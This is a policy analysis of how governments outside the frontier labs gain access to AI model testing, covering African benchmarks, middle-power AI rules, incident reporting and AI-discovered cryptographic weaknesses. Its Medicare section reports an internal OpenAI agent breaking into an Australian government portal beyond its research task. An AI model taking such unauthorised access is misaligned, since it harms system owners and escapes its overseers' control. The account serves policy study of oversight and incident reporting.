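Only two projects reached "high independence", and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI measured how much recorded speech a system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. This took about 20 hours of processor time, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for. South African universities used their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers to build SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing how well models recognise emotion.

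Other African teams designed their tests but depended on companies to run them. Masakhane, a research community, translated two English tests into six African languages for a benchmark called Uhura. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and received free credits from OpenAI, where several co-authors worked. Another benchmark, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of support. The credits made the work possible, but the teams could not count on having them when the next model came out.

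In a study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients to researchers in Barcelona. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, while the Spanish team designed the model and did the analysis. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of hardware can't explain this division. The label "extractive collaboration" fits less well for a study by Georgia Tech and Google, which took information about herbal remedies from published literature, because it had no authors at African institutions and so no obvious collaborators there.

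None of the 12 projects documents early access to a company's model. Their findings could help people decide how to use a model, but they came too late to influence whether or how the company released it.

### How strong is the evidence?

Adan and colleagues call their sample a mapping of visible projects, not a census, and note that a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The two sets of evidence also overlap, because both include Kenya's part in the second and third exercises.

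A bigger problem is that documents cannot show why an institute did not run models. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to concentrate on languages. There was also a good reason to let one institute run everything, because three teams that ran the same maths test separately in the pilot got scores more than six points apart. The organisers of the second exercise said a common format saved time. Adan and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether institutes chose not to run models or couldn't, and plan to interview the people involved.

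France's record suggests that a limited role need not be permanent. In February 2025, France contributed a cybersecurity benchmark but, as far as the records show, ran no tests. By July it was running its own tests, while Kenya had a role much like France's earlier one. Kenya might have started running its own tests in a fourth exercise, but there hasn't been one.

The study finds no documented right for Kenya to repeat the February exercise. But both models were open-weight and Singapore had put the test data on its public, open-source platform, so Kenya could probably have repeated the work without asking anyone, if it had the computers and staff. The obstacle here looks more like a shortage of resources than a lack of authority.

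The central finding has a circularity problem. The definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, so evaluators without infrastructure will score badly on it. Adan and colleagues concede this, but reply that the cases add something because design authority alone never raised independence above "partial". I don't think this reply works. Their coding rules define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a team in that position could not have scored higher, whatever happened in practice.

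Some of the study's coding is also debatable. Under its rule, a team that uses company credits has partial authority over its infrastructure, and the study codes Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, this way. IrokoBench used both credits and grants, but the study codes its infrastructure as external. Coding it as partial would move IrokoBench from "dependent innovation" to "constrained independence".

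Japan's role in the third exercise is uncertain too. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore, but Adan and colleagues list it as a contributor that ran no models. If the Australian page is right, Japan is the only leader that did not run models.

The findings on automated scoring are weaker evidence about power than they first appear. In the third exercise, the automated judges did worst in the languages of people with little control over them, including Telugu and Hindi, which the network tested without an Indian member. But in the second exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead it, and did relatively well in Kiswahili. The developer of one of the two judges in the third exercise also says that it supports only English, which is a simpler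 explanation for some of the errors. Adan and colleagues themselves say that the records cannot show that the distribution of authority caused the failures.

The study is therefore better evidence of who controls a test than of how that control affects the results. Its description of who controls the tests is still useful, because someone who read only the list of participants would assume that all the institutes had learned to run them, and for at least two of them there is no evidence of this.

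### What would change the arrangement

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for future joint exercises and apply them to Kenya's role in July 2025.

| Area | Proposed condition | Kenya, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Every participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: it wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Infrastructure | Every participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met |
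| Access | Written terms that last several years | No public record of the terms |
| Adequacy | Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks the automated judge in each language | Partly met: local tasks, but an unreliable judge |
| Independence | Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: named co-authors, but no documented right to reuse |

They also ask governments and international bodies to fund lasting institutions in Africa that have their own computers, rather than funding one project at a time. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no public record shows that it has dedicated computing power.

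Some of these conditions would take very little to meet. The lead institute could put the right to publish and reuse material into a short agreement before the work starts. In its guidance, the network already calls for checking automated judges against human judgments, and members have reviewers who could do this in each language.

Letting every participant set its own scoring would make the results harder to compare. A reasonable compromise would be for one institute to run the main tests with common scoring, while each of the others designs and runs a smaller set. Australia and Japan did something similar in the second exercise when they repeated Singapore's tests in Mandarin and Japanese, though they did not design new ones.

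Direct access to the model would be the most valuable condition for a country like Kenya. If the model is open-weight, the lead institute could provide this access by lending computing power. If the model is unreleased, the developer would also have to agree, and AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 suggests that even a well-equipped institute can't be sure of getting that agreement.

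## Countries without a frontier developer: rules and responses

A government that can't test a new model before release can still make rules for the people and companies that use it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules that twenty governments had written by 30 July 2026. Very few of them place a binding duty on the company that builds a model.

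### Twenty sets of rules

In this debate, a middle power is a country that hosts no frontier developer but has enough influence as a market or rule-maker to affect how people use models. Schwab and colleagues count a developer as frontier if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold they took from a Californian law. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, are borderline cases, but outside estimates put both companies' models below the threshold.

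The sample consists of the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers wanted to include every major region and needed to be able to work in the languages used. They warn against generalising from the result.

The paper covers laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills that define general-purpose AI (or a branch of it, such as generative AI) or deal with risks specific to such models. It extracts 382 provisions from 101 of these documents, on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. It excludes defence and national security, so a confidential testing agreement with an intelligence agency would not appear in the data.

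Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. South Africa has no relevant provisions, binding or non-binding, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

The gap is clearest in evaluation. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models, six are binding, and two of those apply to the developer: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which contradicts their count. The count is probably more reliable, because it includes a specific Korean article.

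Even these two laws cover different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher and adds two conditions, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of the duties Korea reserves for the most powerful models.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to go further in its present form.

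Counting provisions can understate a government's influence. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but a Japanese expert said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The framework also borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, which helps explain why the EU covers it best.

### Why the rules apply to use

During training, a developer determines much of what a model will be able to do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety training, but people can use it to make them wherever they have access to it. The government of the developer's home country could inspect or license the company during training. Other governments have to act through companies they can regulate, such as local businesses that use the model, platforms that carry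 its output, or banks they supervise.

Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 ban a use of AI, 24 ban a capability and 13 ban a harmful result. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but officials can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

Another option is to demand documents, such as risk assessments and test results. These cost a developer little to provide, but they are also easy to vary by market. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere, give European customers full documentation and give everyone else the minimum. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. The first argument seems right about documentation and the second about safety measures. Safety training that a company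 adds to satisfy EU regulators also protects users in Nigeria, but the reports it sends those regulators may never reach Nigeria.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. Under Japan's June 2026 procurement guideline, suppliers of generative AI complete check sheets on testing, and officials verify the system before deployment and again after a major model update. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. An agency with an ordinary customer account would struggle to answer those questions itself, so it probably has to rely on the developer's tests. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions.

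Public contracts could help pay for more independent tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for domestic testing firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service would certify the firms that met those requirements.

Financial supervisors have similar leverage. In February 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that calls for a yearly outside review of the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers. The central bank has no direct authority over an American developer, but a bank that ignored the guidance would risk its licence, so it has a strong reason to press the developer for answers.

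The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers had little chance of restraining frontier development through their own laws and should concentrate on how people use the models. Schwab and colleagues found that most middle powers had already taken this approach. The choice is realistic, but it leaves those governments little say over a model that a developer is still using internally.

### India

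India has nine of the 101 documents, with twenty provisions covering all four subjects. Only one document is binding. The main ones are these:

| Document | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Amended rules for online intermediaries, February 2026 | Platforms must report certain offences and can lose their protection from liability if they fail to act | Binding |
| Guidelines from CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team | AI-assisted attacks on software flaws come under an existing duty to report cyber incidents within six hours | Guidance |
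| India AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | A national incident database, and human approval before an AI system takes critical actions | Strategy |
| Report of a Reserve Bank of India committee, August 2025 | Adversarial testing and independent audits of AI in finance | Proposal |

India's five provisions on incident reporting cover public authorities, suppliers, platforms and organisations that use AI, but not the developers of models. A report to CERT-In within six hours could help other Indian organisations block the same attack. But officials would learn from it only about a model that attackers already had.

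The proposed national database would deliberately carry no penalties, and the Reserve Bank's committee also wanted a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to reporting. The reasoning is that companies hide fewer mistakes if admitting them is safe. That may work for an Indian bank that deals with its supervisor every month, but a foreign developer with no duty to report would have less reason to volunteer anything.

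These documents also contain few plans for testing frontier models. In this sample, only the November guidelines and New South Wales call for tests of whether people can stop or override an AI system. But India's AI safety institute has no enforcement powers, so it could not require a developer to submit to those tests.

Business Today reported that India's government and technology companies had been in talks with American officials about testing Claude Mythos Preview on critical systems. The talks suggest that American officials' consent mattered as well as Anthropic's. When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing in early June, the *Financial Times* named India among the countries included, and Bloomberg reported that the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services would get the model, along with CERT-In.

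CERT-In's access is the least certain part of this account. Business Today's article also listed ENISA as having been granted access, but ENISA was still negotiating and did not have a Mythos model until September. A report that an agency "will be given access" is therefore weak evidence that its staff were using the model that month.

If CERT-In did get the model on the usual Glasswing terms, it could search Indian government software for flaws but could not test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. For wider tests, the Indian state had to wait for models that anyone could use, such as GLM-5.2, which became available to download later that month.

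### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system

On 23 September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

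OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

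The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said no personal information was exposed.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
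| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it before. OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and then took at least 29 days to tell Australia. In *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, Hall reports that Albanese complained about the company using a generic public email address instead of an official channel for reporting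 security problems.

Australia caused some of the delay itself. Nobody saw the email for about 36 hours, and news of the breach took nine days to get from Services Australia to the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The institute had run models in two of the international network's joint exercises, but it couldn't use that experience until it heard about the breach.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three government systems besides the portal might have been compromised. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed another hack.

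Early access to OpenAI's next product might not have prevented any of this. The agent was running inside the company on an ordinary research task, so Australia could not block a sale or attach conditions to a contract. A pre-release test might have shown that a similar model could break into websites, but only OpenAI had records showing that this agent had done so.

### Would a reporting law have helped?

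At the end of July, Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI, more than any other non-EU jurisdiction in the sample. Only two concerned incident reporting, and the only one of these that applied to developers was non-binding guidance. Schwab and colleagues found that no developer outside the EU had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. OpenAI therefore had no binding duty under AI rules to report the breach to Australia when it found it in August, although other Australian laws may have applied.

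Albanese promised "legal consequences". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, without publishing the findings behind them. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, so the article's headline slightly overstates the plan. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator (The Queenslander, *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach*, 2026) and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). New AI laws are due to start in 2027.

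If Australia had already required developers to report a breach within 72 hours, the limit in the EU's data protection law, OpenAI's report would have been due by 15 August, since it had documented the breach by 12 August. That is at least 26 days before it sent the email. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew of the breach, but a duty to monitor agents as they work might have.

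The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Before the Australian case became public, Schwab and colleagues had warned that duties borrowed from other fields might not apply to an AI incident that caused no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. On OpenAI's account, the Medicare breach comes very close to that description. The Australian review's wording would avoid the problem, because it covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" whether or not they caused serious harm.

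The review also asked for options on a "failure to prevent" offence, which usually makes a company liable for not stopping a wrong done on its behalf, even if nobody in charge intended it. That would suit a case in which OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Hall points out that no court has yet dealt with hacking by an autonomous agent of this kind, so it is hard to predict how existing criminal law would apply.

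Australian law should be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against many other developers, because the company wants to keep doing business in Australia. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Australia and OpenAI should be able to reach an agreement, partly because Australia wants the company there too. A developer with no Australian customers would have much less to lose by ignoring the law.

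### Blocking Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026 over sexualised images. Neither country is in Schwab and colleagues' sample.

A government can order an AI product blocked without seeing inside the model or proving how the developer trained it. If harmful images are already circulating, the government has good reason not to wait for a long evaluation. The developer also loses users when its product is blocked, which gives it a reason to change the product.

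However, a block cuts off a country's users from a service without changing the model. It can't remove images that people have already shared, and somebody abroad can still make new ones of an Indonesian or Malaysian victim. Determined users can often get round the block by routing their traffic through another country, while people who used the chatbot harmlessly lose access too. A government could block a website that hosts an open-weight model, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

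### What each instrument can do after release

These cases involve different kinds of harm, so no single instrument would have suited them all.

| Instrument | What it can achieve | What it cannot undo or prevent | Does it need the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Gets defenders to install fixes and tighten settings within days | Break-ins that have already happened | No |
| Local test | Shows how a model behaves in local languages and on local systems | Earlier use of the model, or copies already downloaded | Only if the model is closed |
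| Blocking | Cuts off most ordinary users and puts pressure on the company | Material already made, and use from abroad | No |
| Investigation | Establishes what happened and supports penalties or new rules | The loss of any data already taken | Usually, because the developer holds the records |
| Procurement condition | Gets evidence from a supplier before officials use the system | Use by criminals, or by anyone else who isn't bound by the contract | Yes |

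For cyberattacks, an advisory is probably the most useful of these. It takes effect quickly and works just as well when the attacker uses a downloaded model, but people can ignore it.

An investigation is slow, but it can produce evidence that the other responses would not. Australia has a public record of who knew what, and when, because a senator asked for the documents. Investigators still depend heavily on the developer for the initial information. If OpenAI had not searched its old records, or had not disclosed what it found, there might have been nothing to investigate.

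Procurement works best before a government depends on a product. Once thousands of officials use a model every day, a threat to cancel the contract is less credible. A small country may also find that a developer would rather lose the sale than change its model. Schwab and colleagues note that several sizeable economies asking for the same evidence would have more influence.

### Harms that a laboratory abroad would miss

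Some harms are hard to find without local knowledge, so a test after release is not always a poor substitute for an early one. An evaluator in London can measure how well a model imitates a voice, but whether the imitation would fool a bank in Tel Aviv also depends on how that bank checks its callers. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told the institutions it supervises to report suspicions involving generative AI or deepfakes, and their reports could reveal methods that no laboratory had thought to try. Local knowledge also matters for elections, because a fake recording does damage only if voters recognise the politician and find the words believable.

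Languages are the best-documented example, because the network's joint exercises found that both models and automated judges behaved differently in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. A Chilean expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues argued that regulators who know their own sector can keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, but accepted that this leaves elected politicians with less control.

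The argument is weaker for Grok, because a laboratory anywhere, not just in Jakarta, could have checked whether the model would make sexualised images of real people. But American and British government testing concentrates on national security risks. The harms that matter most to countries outside those arrangements may be ones that the governments with early access are not looking for, even when the tests would be easy to run.

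Local evidence also tends to emerge after someone has been harmed, and it may not be shared widely. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one organisation to report on matters within its own control. No body in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining reports from different developers and users, so five regulators could each see one case of the same failure and treat it as an isolated mistake.

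Their study proposes that countries share their incident records with the EU's AI Office, which could use its legal powers to follow them up. India's proposed database could supply such records. The AI Office would still decide which records to pursue, and its small enforcement unit would probably have to leave many uninvestigated.

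## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI: who was told first

In December 2026, governments learned that AI companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Neither the companies nor the US government would say publicly which algorithms were affected, whereas OpenAI could tell Australia which system its agent had entered in the Medicare breach. Other governments needed to know what the models had found, which is a separate problem from getting access to the models.

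### What the cryptography protects

Cryptography keeps data secret from anyone without the right key. It protects bank logins, private chats, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). It also produces digital signatures, which a phone checks to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer before installing it.

Much of cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product would take impractically long. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on this difference. Cryptographers trust RSA because people have tried for decades to find a shortcut and failed, but nobody has proved that the reverse calculation has to be hard. A new mathematical idea can therefore weaken a system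 without any new hardware.

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families in use. Post-quantum cryptography is a set of replacement algorithms that run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand quantum ones. Two of the main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

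### Two sets of findings

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from an internal Claude model. One describes a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

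The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* the same month. It found that the attack did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST wrote on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

The other findings, still unpublished, concern cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

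| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Concern | The mathematics behind the main new standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Public since | 30 November | 2 December, without details |
| Known outside reviewers | The expert panel, and now anyone who reads the papers | The US government; Britain has confirmed the discovery |

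The two sets were easy to confuse, because the US government's warning about the second came only two days after Anthropic published the first. The official advice is also slightly uncomfortable, because governments are telling people to move to lattice-based standards in the same week that Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The move still makes sense, since the panel found no break in the new standards. But Anthropic's lower confidence is a good reason to build systems whose algorithms can be replaced again later, which the NCSC calls "cryptographic agility" and wants to be part of the move.

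### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Withheld | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and tell the US government |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, stop AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources |
| Unknown, by 3 December | The US tells Britain's NCSC through classified channels, and Cloudflare, an American internet company, gets a briefing |
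| 2 December | The NSA and two other US agencies announce the discoveries without naming an algorithm or a company |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms that the discovery is real |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI identify themselves as the finders |

The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, gives the best clue to how long the US government knew before the public did. One source said Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October. If the discovery caused that pause, the government knew by the end of October, at least 32 days before it warned the public.

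The pause might instead have come from the NSA's worry about where AI research on cryptographic attacks was heading. In July, Anthropic had published two earlier attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The NSA has pushed back on reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

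On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Separately, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day, but their support doesn't show that all eight knew the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing.

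### What other governments have said

Britain's government is the only foreign one known to have said publicly that the US told it about the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had learned of it from its American partner. He called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the information came through an intelligence relationship. There is no public sign that AISI's testing agreements with the two companies played any part.

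Germany's position is less clear. On 30 November its cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was examining a rumour that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 encryption, which is widely used in finance. Elon Musk had written that he had "heard this from a few people" (The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the *Financial Times* later reported that the companies' research had not broken RSA-2048.

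The BSI called for stronger encryption on 3 December, after the NSA's notice (Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026)). It may have had a confidential briefing by then, but an agency relying on news reports would probably have acted the same way in public. European experts worry about depending on American intelligence for this kind of information, according to a Politico report summarised in UNN's *Европу беспокоит возможный контроль США над шифрованием из-за ИИ* (2026).

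### What a government can do without the details

A government can start by listing where its systems use RSA and elliptic curves, then replace them, beginning with the most important systems. Prince advised assuming that anything using either one is affected. New equipment should support the post-quantum standards from the start, because some hardware can't be upgraded later. For American systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

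Large technology companies will do some of the work. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically would get the improvement without doing anything. Google and Mozilla have sped up their own moves to post-quantum encryption. Governments will have to handle most of the rest themselves, such as old industrial equipment or software written for one ministry.

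Which encryption to replace first depends on how long the secrets it protects must last. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them. Suppose a document must stay secret for *x* years, the move to new cryptography takes *y* years, and an attack becomes usable after *z* years. A document sent just before the move is complete stays safe only if *z* is at least *x* + *y*. This rule of thumb is associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca.

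Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030, so *y* is about four years. A document that must stay secret for ten years is then safe only if a usable attack is at least 14 years away. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, which would reduce that minimum to about ten and a half years. For digital signatures, the move usually only has to finish before a usable attack exists, because an attacker can't forge one until then.

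Officials have said there is no immediate threat, from which other governments can conclude only that *z* is greater than zero. A briefing could give them a better estimate. The NCSC was briefed and kept its 2030 deadline, which may be mildly reassuring, though Whitehouse also stressed that the deadline isn't optional. NIST, however, plans a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older algorithms. A government that hasn't been briefed can't tell which is the better guide.

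Some outsiders have tried to work out the missing details from the advice. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several methods not approved for their systems, but does not say that anyone has broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source he considered reliable. Neither account is confirmed, and cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" long before anybody can use an attack on it in practice.

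### What it has to take on trust

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) separates the companies' claims that readers can check from those they must take on trust. Anyone can eventually see whether the companies have moved their own systems. Readers must take on trust almost everything about the weaknesses themselves, including how severe they are and the claim that the new standards do not share them. Soghoian points out that NIST's stated confidence appears to cover only the published lattice research.

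The companies, the US agencies and the NCSC agree that there is no immediate threat. Their agreement is less reassuring than three independent assessments would be, because the NCSC got its information from the US and the US got it from the companies. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is valid suggests British experts checked it, but he didn't explain how.

An outsider can sometimes check an attack without learning how it works. If an attack is fast enough to run, a government could create a test key and ask the company to recover it. This wouldn't work for a result that shortens a calculation somewhat but leaves it far too long to run. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, explains that subtler results of this kind are much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right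 statement.

Other governments also can't find out whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it might have had a reason to keep it secret. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can answer this. Whitehouse called the discovery "new", which is some evidence that the NSA had not found it earlier, but an ally might not know everything the NSA knows.

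### The comparison with ordinary disclosure

Security researchers usually handle a software flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it time, often 90 days, to prepare a fix, and then publish the details. If the flaw affects several companies, all of them may get advance notice on condition that they keep the flaw secret. Anthropic broadly followed this practice in April, when it described only those flaws found by Mythos Preview that the software's makers had already fixed.

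A weakness in an algorithm doesn't fit this practice well. No single company makes the algorithm, and thousands of organisations have built it into their products. The only fix may be to replace it, which takes years. If the 90 days had started on 31 October, publishing the method when they ended on 29 January 2027 would expose almost everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until months after that date.

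The case for secrecy is therefore stronger than it would be for a software flaw. If the algorithm were named, attackers could use their own models to search it for the weakness. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of ordinary criminals, which would make other governments the most likely attackers. Each additional government briefed on the weakness might then be able to use it. Most defenders don't need to know the method, since they should move to the new standards whichever older algorithm is affected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

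The case for wider briefing is that defenders can't replace everything at once. An agency that knew which algorithm was affected and roughly what resources an attack would require could decide, without knowing the method, whether to start with its diplomatic messages, its software signatures or something else. Without that information, it may upgrade the wrong systems first, or rush. Soghoian fears that a hurried upgrade could take important systems offline, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking publicly for it instead of the NSA.

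Cloudflare also knew at least part of the secret, so it isn't confined to governments. Telling Cloudflare early was sensible because it handles traffic for many websites, but a national cybersecurity agency has a comparable claim. Anthropic set a precedent for confidential review when it let outside cryptographers check the lattice results before publication. It would be reasonable to keep the method secret while telling more allied agencies which algorithms to replace first. That information could leak, but if the outsiders have guessed correctly, attackers already have much of it.

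The companies could also have published a hash of their findings. In April, Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of unrepaired flaws so that outsiders could later confirm what it had known. The joint statement of 5 December contains no hash. A hash would not have helped anyone choose which systems to repair, but it would have let other governments check part of the companies' account later.

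The NSA may soon have more control over who learns of such discoveries. Reuters' sources say it is considering requiring a "first look" at any significant AI-backed code-breaking result, and security clearances for people who do such sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. One source said some cryptographers from outside the US could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

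Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. In their statement, the two companies similarly noted that American labs are not the only ones, and cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If they are right, secrecy gives governments only limited time to respond, and those that have not been briefed will have less of it.

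## Proposals for wider early access

The governments in these cases faced different obstacles. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to demand models but few people to test them. AISI has the people but needs the companies' permission. Kenya's institute can write and mark tests, but there is no record of it having direct access to the models. A proposal that removes one obstacle, whether permission, law, security, money or skill, can therefore leave a government blocked by another.

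### A legal duty to submit models

A law could require developers to submit new models for outside testing before release. In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", although that sentence does not mention testing. The Substack writer oliritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and wants ministers to keep it through a new regulator, which would make the voluntary Seoul commitments compulsory. Most frontier developers agreed in those commitments to manage their models' risks, test them before deployment and tell governments how they had done so.

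The case for regulating the model as well as its use is partly practical. A government that wants models to resist jailbreaks can more easily ask a few developers once than ask thousands of businesses that only rent the model and can't change it. After the release of Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex made a simpler argument, that without a legal duty, AISI has no recourse when a company refuses.

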